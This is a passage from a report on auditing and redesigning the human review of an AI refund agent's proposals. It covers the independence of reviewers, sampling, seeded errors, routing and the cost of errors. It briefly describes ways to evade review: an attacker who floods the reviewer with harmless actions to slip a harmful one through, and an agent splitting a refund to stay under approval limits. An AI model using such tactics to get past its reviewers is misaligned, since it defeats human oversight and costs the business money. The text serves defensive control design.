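**Time.** The PCAOB staff's list of design questions covers how often a review takes place but not the reviewer's workload. Workload may matter little for a finance chief who discusses four branches each month, but it can determine whether someone reviewing an agent's proposals catches the errors. A clerk who receives 200 proposals in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. If the auditor needs five minutes to check one properly, the design has failed.

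**Independence.** The auditor finds out who sets the clerk's targets, who writes the clerk's appraisal and who can reverse a refusal. If the head of the team that runs the agent holds all three powers, the auditor should treat that as a design fault, even if every recent decision looks sound.

### Testing the operation

For the second part, the auditor draws separate samples of past approvals, refusals and edits from the logs, because reviewers may treat them differently. The UK's ICO describes an employer whose software rated job applicants red, amber or green. The recruiting manager had been trained to review all the scores, but concentrated on green applicants, looked at some amber ones, and only glanced at red ones before rejecting them. An auditor who sampled only the people who reached an interview would have found careful reviews and missed the hasty rejections.

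Review can also differ between shifts and teams. PCAOB inspectors criticised firms that tested controls at some of a client's locations and assumed the rest were the same. In the shop, a sample taken only from weekday mornings would be weak evidence about review on Sunday night.

The auditor then repeats the reviews. In the PCAOB staff's example, each branch controller compares the branch's expenses with the forecast and the previous year, investigates differences above a set amount, and discusses the results with the finance chief. The auditor obtains the information the controller used, repeats the analysis, and compares the findings with the controller's. The auditor also observes some of the meetings or reads summaries of them to see what the finance chief learned and whether anyone corrected the accounts.

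The shop's auditor could judge each sampled refund twice. The first judgment would use a saved copy of the clerk's screen, with the clerk's decision hidden, and the second would use all the shop's records. If the clerk approved a refund that the auditor can tell is wrong from the saved screen, the review failed even though the screen showed enough to catch the error. If the error appears only in the fuller records, the screen left out information the clerk needed. The auditor probably has more time per case than the clerk did, so an error the clerk missed may be a sign of overload. Competent people also disagree about doubtful claims, so a different answer is a reason to examine the case but doesn't prove the clerk was wrong.

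Because wrong refunds are rare, the auditor will usually need seeded errors as well to estimate the catch rate.

Escalated and timed-out cases should make up a larger share of the sample than of all cases, because they include the hardest decisions and depend on several people. The auditor checks who accepted each case, whether the payment stayed on hold, what the agent did in the meantime and whether it followed the final decision. A case can also go to the wrong person. In an example from Emett and colleagues, an AI system sent an audit project to a junior employee because somebody had filled in the "expertise" field incorrectly.

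A few lapses don't necessarily mean the step has failed. The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective without working perfectly every time. It also notes that auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control doesn't work than to conclude that it does. An auditor who finds in the first 40 cases that clerks never open photographs after 17:00 can report it at once.

### Rating the faults and testing again

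Suppose the shop's payment system releases any refund that nobody has reviewed by 18:00, and every refund released this way so far has been valid. Under the PCAOB's standard, the fault could still be severe, because severity depends on whether the control could reasonably fail and how much damage would follow, not on whether damage has already happened. If 50 claims averaging 180 euros arrived over a weekend when no clerk was working, the system could pay out 9,000 euros without review.

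Another control may limit the damage. If the agent's payment key allows only 2,000 euros a day, the shop can lose at most 4,000 euros over the two days. The auditor has to test that limit before giving the shop credit for it. Small faults can also add up. A reviewer may be able to cope with a crowded screen or a short deadline, but be unable to check properly when faced with both.

The shop needs to adapt the financial scale so that it also counts harm to the customer. Financial auditors look for mistakes large enough to matter in a company's accounts, and a wrongly refused refund of 600 euros is too small to matter by that standard.

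For each fault, Emett and colleagues recommend a log of the problem, its root cause, the correction and the results of later tests. A manager may skip the later tests and close a fault on the day the new screen goes live, but the PCAOB lets auditors rely on a new control only after it has run long enough for them to test it. The shop's auditor should therefore wait a few weeks and draw a new sample from the decisions made in that time. The PCAOB also tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that staff can't predict them.

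### What to record for each decision

An auditor can repeat a review only if the shop has kept what the clerk saw. A link to the customer's account won't do, because the account may have changed since. For each refund that goes to a person, the shop needs to keep:

- the customer's request, the exact action the agent proposed, and the screen as it stood when the clerk decided
- the versions of the model, its instructions, the routing rules and the screen
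- the rule that sent the case to a person
- the clerk's identity and role, the records they opened, the time they took and the number of cases waiting
- the decision, any change to the proposal, and the reason
- what happened next, including escalations, missed deadlines, the final payment and any later correction

Much of this goes beyond existing guidance. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, recommends logging when reviewers override an AI system and why. But the errors reviewers miss are among the approvals, so the shop has to record approvals in the same detail.

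Because the records contain personal data about customers and clerks, the shop should limit who can see them and how long it keeps them. Emett and colleagues suggest matching the amount of documentation to the importance of the decision, aiming for "traceability, not paperwork". Looking up an order needs much less documentation than making a 900-euro payment.

### When to audit again

Regular audits, which Singapore's framework recommends, can reveal a slow decline. Some events shouldn't wait for the next date in the calendar. The PCAOB lists things that make a control riskier, including changes in the volume or type of transactions, changes in key staff and a history of errors. Emett and colleagues add changes to an AI system's model, instructions, data sources and safety filters, and want companies to reassess the risks before such a change affects their operations. For an agent workflow,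 these suggest the following triggers:

| Event | What to test again |
| --- | --- |
| New model or new instructions for the agent | The list of likely errors, and whether the screen would reveal them |
| New routing rule or automatic check | Which cases reach a person and which no longer do |
| Sharp rise in volume | Time per case, missed deadlines and a fresh sample of decisions |
| New reviewers, manager or targets | Competence, independence and a fresh sample of decisions |
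| New tool or type of action for the agent | The whole design, starting with a new trace |
| Serious error found after approval | The failed case, then similar ones |

A supplier may change a model without the customer noticing. In an example from Emett and colleagues, an update to a supplier's text-recognition software made a contract-reading system less accurate. Quarterly monitoring revealed the problem, and the team reversed the update within 24 hours. With quarterly checks, however, a fault can go unnoticed for up to three months. A company can shorten the delay by asking its supplier to announce changes and by running a set of known cases whenever the version number changes.

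Asking whether a review step has changed is a poor substitute for testing it again. PCAOB inspectors criticised a firm that had tested highly subjective controls three to six months before year end and then made only general inquiries about changes.

### Who should audit

The manager of the refund team shouldn't audit the team's reviews. The PCAOB tells auditors not to use the work of people with low objectivity, however competent they are, and its staff consider testers less objective if they report to the person responsible for the control. On that basis, the agent's developers and its supplier are poor choices too. A company's internal audit department will usually be more independent, and a small shop could hire an outside accountant for a few days a year.

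The PCAOB also rules out people with low competence. An accountant auditing the review step may know how to draw a sample but not how to recognise a forged receipt, and so may need help from an experienced clerk on another team. Like the people who challenge a bank's models, the auditor also needs enough influence to get faults corrected.

Auditors must be able to choose their own cases, see the original records and speak to reviewers without a manager present. Financial auditors have some protection when a client restricts their work, because the PCAOB requires them to withhold an opinion or withdraw from the job. A company could adopt the same rule internally, so a team that refuses to hand over its logs couldn't describe its review step as audited.

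Reporting a fault may not be enough when an agent can pay hundreds of refunds before the next management meeting. The auditor needs the power to suspend the agent, or at least to refer the matter to a named executive who must decide within hours whether to suspend it. The auditor should also be able to suspend the review step, so that the company stops treating the clerk's approval as a safeguard. The actions that depended on that approval must then wait, go to another reviewer or fall under a strict automatic limit, because letting them go ahead without any check would make things worse.

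Letting auditors suspend an agent has two drawbacks. An auditor who helps run a workflow may later have to audit their own decisions, and a mistaken suspension leaves customers waiting for their money. To reduce both problems, the company could let the auditor suspend an agent for a day or two but not design the repair, and have an executive outside the agent's team decide whether to restart it.

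### What companies do in practice

For *AI Adoption Research*, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology surveyed 3,500 British businesses by telephone between February and May 2025. Of those using AI, 84 per cent reported at least some human input or checking, 67 per cent reported a significant amount, and 2 per cent reported none. The survey didn't measure how many errors this checking catches. The interviewers also asked for the person responsible for technology, who may not know what reviewers actually do.

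For *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO gathered evidence on the use of AI in hiring from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most believed that their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand. The ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions. It frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to read the answers of low-scoring applicants, and employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications.

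In an example from the ICO's *Key findings*, a company receives around 10,000 applications for 100 early-career jobs. Spending five minutes on each application would take more than 800 hours.

The employers had volunteered, and the ICO stresses that its work was "not an audit or investigation". It named no employers and did not study outcomes, so its findings don't show how many good applicants the managers wrongly rejected. Volunteers may also be more confident in their procedures than other employers, so procedures elsewhere could be worse.

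The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) reports that only 1 per cent of UK businesses handling digital personal data, and 10 per cent of large ones, said in 2024 that they used automated decision-making. The ICO suggests that the figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement. If much of that involvement resembles the glance at the red applicants, more businesses are automating decisions than reported it.

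A few of the employers regularly checked their recruitment results for bias, which can reveal unfair patterns but not which errors a manager missed. The ICO's account of human involvement contains no mention of an employer planting errors or repeating its managers' reviews to count their misses. So neither that account nor the DSIT survey provides evidence that these companies test their reviewers. Some may do so privately, and many countries legally require airports to test theirs.

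Existing guidance does little to push companies to measure their reviewers' accuracy. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) says the ICO wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with an AI system and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its output. The ICO's audit toolkit now recommends a documented test plan with a sampling method and target accuracy rates, but those tests measure the AI system's accuracy, not the reviewer's.

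Emett and colleagues wrote their guidance for COSO, a body sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations. KPMG's *COSO releases Gen AI roadmap* (2026) distinguishes such guidance from COSO's frameworks, which set authoritative expectations. The guidance recommends periodic reviews of how well people operate controls. Its suggested measures for agent workflows include override and escalation rates, but not the share of errors that reviewers catch.

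## One workflow redesigned, with numbers

Suppose an audit finds that the refund review at a large online shop stops very few bad refunds. The shop's agent proposes 2,000 refunds a day, and one reviewer has to approve each of them. The shop redesigns the review on these invented assumptions:

- Of the 2,000 proposals, 20 are harmful, meaning that they would pay money the shop doesn't owe. Sixteen are for 300 euros each and four are for 60 euros each.
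- The reviewer has six hours of working attention a day and costs 30 euros an hour.
- In the old workflow, the reviewer sees every proposal and catches 14 per cent of the harmful ones. Approved payments leave at once.
- In the new workflow, rules and an automatic check settle the routine cases and send 120 proposals to the reviewer. These include all 16 of the large harmful refunds and none of the small ones. The reviewer catches 70 per cent.
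- Every payment in the new workflow waits 24 hours. Overnight, software compares it with warehouse records and other claims. This leads the shop to cancel half of the small harmful refunds and one in five of the large ones that would otherwise go out.

Six hours is 21,600 seconds, so the old workflow gives the reviewer 10.8 seconds per proposal. The reviewer stops 14% of the 20 harmful refunds each day, or about 3. The other 17 cost the shop about 4,300 euros a day.

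In the new workflow, the reviewer has three minutes for each of the 120 cases and stops 0.7 × 16 = 11.2 harmful refunds, or about 11. That leaves 9:

| What happens to the other nine | Number | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer approves, shop cancels within 24 hours | 1 | 0 |
| Reviewer approves, shop pays | 4 | 1,200 euros |
| Never reaches the reviewer, shop cancels within 24 hours | 2 | 0 |
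| Never reaches the reviewer, shop pays | 2 | 120 euros |

The shop can ask the six customers it paid to return the money, but the example assumes that none do. The daily loss is therefore about 1,300 euros, 3,000 less than before. Adding only the 24-hour hold and the overnight comparison to the old review would have reduced the loss to about 3,400 euros, so some of the improvement is not due to the reviewer.

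The redesign also makes things worse for some customers. Nearly 2,000 people with valid claims wait an extra day for their money. If the reviewer wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the 104 harmless cases in the queue, about five customers a day have to argue for a refund they are owed. If the agent also rejected claims by itself, the customers it wrongly turned away would need to be counted separately.

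### How realistic the assumptions are

A 1 per cent rate of harmful proposals is plausible. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that can issue refunds for Keeta, a food-delivery business owned by the Chinese company Meituan. In simulated conversations, inspection confirmed failures in 6.42 per cent of cases for the agent's first version and 1.97 per cent after five rounds of retraining, compared with 4.60 per cent for the model it was built to replace. These failures include more than wrong payments, so the rate of harmful refunds could be much lower.

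The 14 per cent catch rate comes from Anthropic's study of testers at approval prompts, who were judging commands, not refunds, so the shop would have to replace it with its own figure.

There is some evidence that routing could find 16 of the 20. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a refund desk and inserted 300 faults into correct runs, such as skipping the eligibility check or refunding the wrong amount. Fixed rules caught 67 per cent of the faults, and a small language model told to check each step caught 86 per cent. Neither raised a false alarm in 100 correct runs, but with so few runs the model's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6 per cent. At that rate it would send about 70 harmless refunds a day to the shop's reviewer, who has room for 104.

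The same model did much worse when it saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. It flagged 33 per cent of the correct runs, and at that rate the shop's check would flag about 650 harmless refunds a day. It also could not detect a skipped eligibility check, because the reply was the same either way. The shop's automatic check therefore has to read the agent's steps. However, the faults in Mohammadi's study were mistakes by the agent, and a customer's forged photograph could still pass a check of every step.

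The 70 per cent catch rate is a guess, because nobody has shown that these changes raise a refund reviewer's rate from 14 per cent to that level. Three minutes with the right records should help. Harmful refunds also make up 13 per cent of the new queue instead of 1 per cent, so the reviewer is more likely to keep expecting them.

### Where the gain disappears

In the redesigned workflow, routing flags 80% of harmful refunds for review, and the reviewer catches 70% of those. The workflow therefore catches 56% of harmful refunds (80% × 70%) before the overnight comparison, compared with 14% in the old workflow.

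If that product falls to 14 per cent, the reviewer stops no more harmful refunds than before. This happens at a 70 per cent catch rate if the routing finds only 4 of the 20 harmful refunds, or at a 17.5 per cent catch rate if it finds 16. Extra time is no use without good routing, because 120 proposals chosen at random would include only 1.2 harmful ones on average, and the reviewer would stop fewer than one a day.

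The table shows what happens if the assumptions are too optimistic. When the routing finds only 8 harmful refunds, the 8 extra misses are all large refunds.

| Case | Harmful refunds the reviewer sees | Catch rate | Stopped by the reviewer | Daily loss (euros) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old workflow | 20 | 14% | 2.8 | 4,300 |
| Old workflow plus 24-hour hold | 20 | 14% | 2.8 | 3,400 |
| Redesign | 16 | 70% | 11.2 | 1,300 |
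| Routing finds only 8 | 8 | 70% | 5.6 | 2,600 |
| Reviewer catches only 30% | 16 | 30% | 4.8 | 2,800 |
| Both problems | 8 | 30% | 2.4 | 3,400 |

With both problems, the redesign does no better than the old review with a 24-hour hold. The redesign would also be a mistake if the shop's reviewer was already catching more than 56 per cent in the old queue.

If the volume doubles, the routing sends the reviewer 240 cases a day, 32 of them harmful. The reviewer could spend 90 seconds on each, but would then stop more than 11 harmful cases only if the catch rate stayed above 35 per cent, which it might not. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on patent examiners who had fewer hours per application after being promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

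The reviewer could instead keep to three minutes per case and leave 120 cases a day unreviewed. If the shop holds those payments, the backlog grows by 120 a day. If it pays them, 16 more large harmful refunds get past the reviewer. A second reviewer would cost 180 euros a day and prevent about 2,700 euros of those losses.

A sudden rise in volume may be an attack. Turan simulated an attacker who tires the reviewer with harmless actions and hides one harmful action among them. When the guard sent 88 per cent of routine actions for review, an attacker who used 50 harmless actions had a 40 per cent chance of success. When it sent 26 per cent, the attacker had no chance until there were about 100 harmless actions. These results depend on Turan's assumed fatigue curve, but they give the shop a reason to investigate a surge in small claims before relaxing its rules.

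### What changes at each step

| Old step | New step | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reviewer sees all 2,000 proposals | Rules send refunds over 500 euros or to a new card, and the automatic check fills the remaining places up to 120 | 120 cases at three minutes each take six hours |
| A rule looks at each refund separately | The limit covers everything a customer receives in a week, including credits and free replacements | The agent can't avoid review by splitting a payment |
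| The screen shows the agent's summary | The screen shows the order, photograph and earlier refunds, then asks for the reviewer's own figure before showing the agent's | The reviewer can notice a wrong amount |
| The payment leaves on approval | The payment waits 24 hours | The shop can still cancel it |
| Doubtful cases go to a shared inbox | A named fraud specialist owns each case, and a named deputy takes over after 30 minutes | Someone has to answer, and the payment stays on hold until they do |
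| The reviewer's target is 2,000 cases a day | There is no target for cases cleared, and a refusal with a sensible documented reason counts in the reviewer's favour | Careful checking no longer harms the reviewer's appraisal |
| Managers look at the approval rate | Each month the shop adds 60 seeded refunds before the routing stage | The shop can tell whether the routing or the reviewer missed an error |

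The weekly limit follows a point in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026). A support agent that needs approval for large refunds could pay out the same amount in several small credits, so the paper ties approval to paying out value by any route. The shop's limit also has to apply when several customers share an address.

An agent can escalate a request itself. In an example from *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a customer wants a refund on an $899-a-month plan. The agent is allowed to refund at most $500, so it opens a ticket for a billing administrator and promises an answer within one business day.

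The sixty seeded refunds a month come to two a day, so even if the routing sends all of them to the reviewer, they add only about six minutes of reviewing a day.

### Redesigns of real review queues

The best published comparison comes from breast cancer screening. In the Capital Region of Denmark, two radiologists used to read every mammogram. From November 2021, an AI system scored each one. One radiologist read those it scored as probably normal, and two read the rest with the AI's help. *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, 2024) compared 60,751 women screened before the change with 58,246 screened after it. Readings fell by 33.5 per cent. The share of women with a detected cancer rose from 0.70 to 0.82 per cent, and false positives fell from 2.39 to 1.63 per cent.

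Some of the extra cancers may have been found because women had gone longer since their previous screening. The median gap rose from 845 to 993 days, which gave tumours longer to grow. A before-and-after comparison can't separate this from the effect of the redesign.

A Swedish trial called MASAI avoided the problem by running both designs at once. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening, which also used one or two readers depending on the AI's score, or to standard double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI-supported screening detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent for standard reading. Both correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, which the readers may have missed, were slightly less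 common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76), but the difference could be due to chance. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

These results support giving suspicious cases more human attention. They don't show that the shop can safely leave 94 per cent of its cases without a reviewer, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images, so the gain didn't come from routing alone.

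Medication alerts show that the effect of a flag depends on what happens next. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied 2.56 million prescriptions at a Shanghai hospital in 2024. Rules flagged 4.84 per cent of them, close to the 6 per cent that the shop sends for review. Doctors could ignore a reminder, but a warning required them to revise the prescription or give a reason, and a mandatory block required them to revise it. The hospital stopped 1 per cent of the prescriptions with reminders, 54 per cent of those with warnings and 97 per cent of those with mandatory blocks. Part of the gap may reflect the kinds of problem that triggered each level.

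Pharmacists reviewed only 1,384 of the 123,914 flagged prescriptions. If an online pharmacist didn't answer within 30 seconds, the prescription was issued. In April the pharmacists revised a dosage rule for a nasal spray, and the share of flagged prescriptions that the hospital stopped rose from 22 per cent in March to 40 per cent in May. By December the share had fallen to 33 per cent, about what the earlier trend would have produced without the revision. A team that tested its redesign only in the first month could miss a similar decline.

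Other redesigns have reduced reviewers' work but haven't been shown to help them catch more. Alexander, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity*, followed 445 patients with implanted heart monitors in Scotland. After an AI filter was switched on, the alerts that staff reviewed fell by 1,752 a year, from 4,261 to 2,509. The filter removed only 1,007, so something else must also have changed. The study didn't measure what happened to the patients.

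At Sheba Medical Center in Israel, a new medication system produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the old one and over eight times as many prescription changes, according to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*. If the second figure is per alert, total changes fell by about 92 per cent. The shop should therefore compare the total number of harmful refunds stopped, not the number per case reviewed.

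### Measure, compare, then switch

The shop should start by measuring the old workflow, because otherwise it can't know whether the redesign is an improvement. For a month, it adds seeded refunds to the existing queue and records the catch rate, false alarms and losses.

Next, it tests the new routing on past cases that it didn't use to choose the rules, as Chatrath and colleagues do. The old workflow still makes the decisions during this test. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses a limited number of expert judgements to select a rule for handing work to AI. The selected rule meets a quality standard with a chosen probability, but this guarantee holds only if the rule stays fixed, so a manager who adjusts the thresholds every week would lose it.

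A hospital laboratory in Beijing introduced, in similar stages, the automatic release of thyroid test results. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes 503 simulated cases, a five-day trial, three months of routine use and then a revision of the rules. The system released about three quarters of the results without manual review. During the trial, senior staff checked 151 of the 4,540 results it had passed and found no errors.

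The shop would learn little from a check of that size. Only 4 of its 1,880 automatically settled refunds are harmful, so a random sample of 151 would contain none of them about 72 per cent of the time. Seeded refunds are a better test of the routing.

The shop then runs both designs side by side, as MASAI did. It randomly assigns each customer to one of them, so each design gets about 1,000 proposals and three hours of review a day. The reviewer alternates which design to review in the morning and which in the afternoon, so that tiredness affects both equally. Both designs use the 24-hour hold, so that the shop is testing only the review.

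If the two designs catch 14 and 56 per cent of harmful refunds, about 17 seeds in each half should be enough to detect the difference. If the new reviewer catches only 30 per cent, the whole workflow catches 24 per cent, and the shop needs about 240 seeds in each half. At five a day in each half, that takes 48 days.

If the new design performs better than the old one, a named manager approves the switch. Jiang and colleagues required a new version of their agent to pass an offline test and a comparison on live traffic, and to get human approval. They also kept the old model available as a fallback. The shop's old review would be a poor fallback because it stopped so little. The shop would do better to keep enough trained staff to settle the largest claims by hand.

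### When to narrow the agent's powers or withdraw it

The shop should set a limit on daily losses from wrong refunds before it sees the results. Settling 2,000 claims by hand at three minutes each would take 100 hours a day. With the agent, the work takes six hours of staff time, which saves 2,820 euros a day in wages. Suppose the agent costs 320 euros a day to run, leaving a net saving of 2,500 euros, and wrong refunds cost the shop 500 euros a day when staff did all the work. The shop is then better off without the agent if wrong refunds cost it more than 2,500 + 500 = 3,000 euros a day.

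The old workflow lost 4,300 euros, so on these numbers the shop would have been better off without an agent. To keep the loss below 3,000 euros in the redesign, the reviewer has to stop at least four of the large harmful refunds a day. If the routing finds all 16, the reviewer has to catch 25 per cent of them. If the reviewer catches 70 per cent, the routing has to find at least six.

If the results fall short of this, the shop should hold the affected payments, repair the routing or the screen, and repeat the test. If they fall short again, or if nobody can measure the catch rate, it should withdraw the agent or take away the powers that cause the losses. In Chatrath and colleagues' method, an agent doesn't qualify for deployment if no tested review policy meets the target.

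Narrowing the agent's powers may be worthwhile even if the redesign works. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 claims are for more than 100 euros, and the shop gives those back to staff. Staff need 20 hours a day to handle them, which costs 420 euros more than the reviewer did. The daily loss falls from about 1,300 euros to at most 620, with 120 from the agent's small refunds and up to 500 from the staff's own mistakes. The shop gains about 230 euros a day compared with the redesign. If 800 claims were over 100 euros, the extra wages would exceed the losses they prevented, and the redesign would be the better choice.
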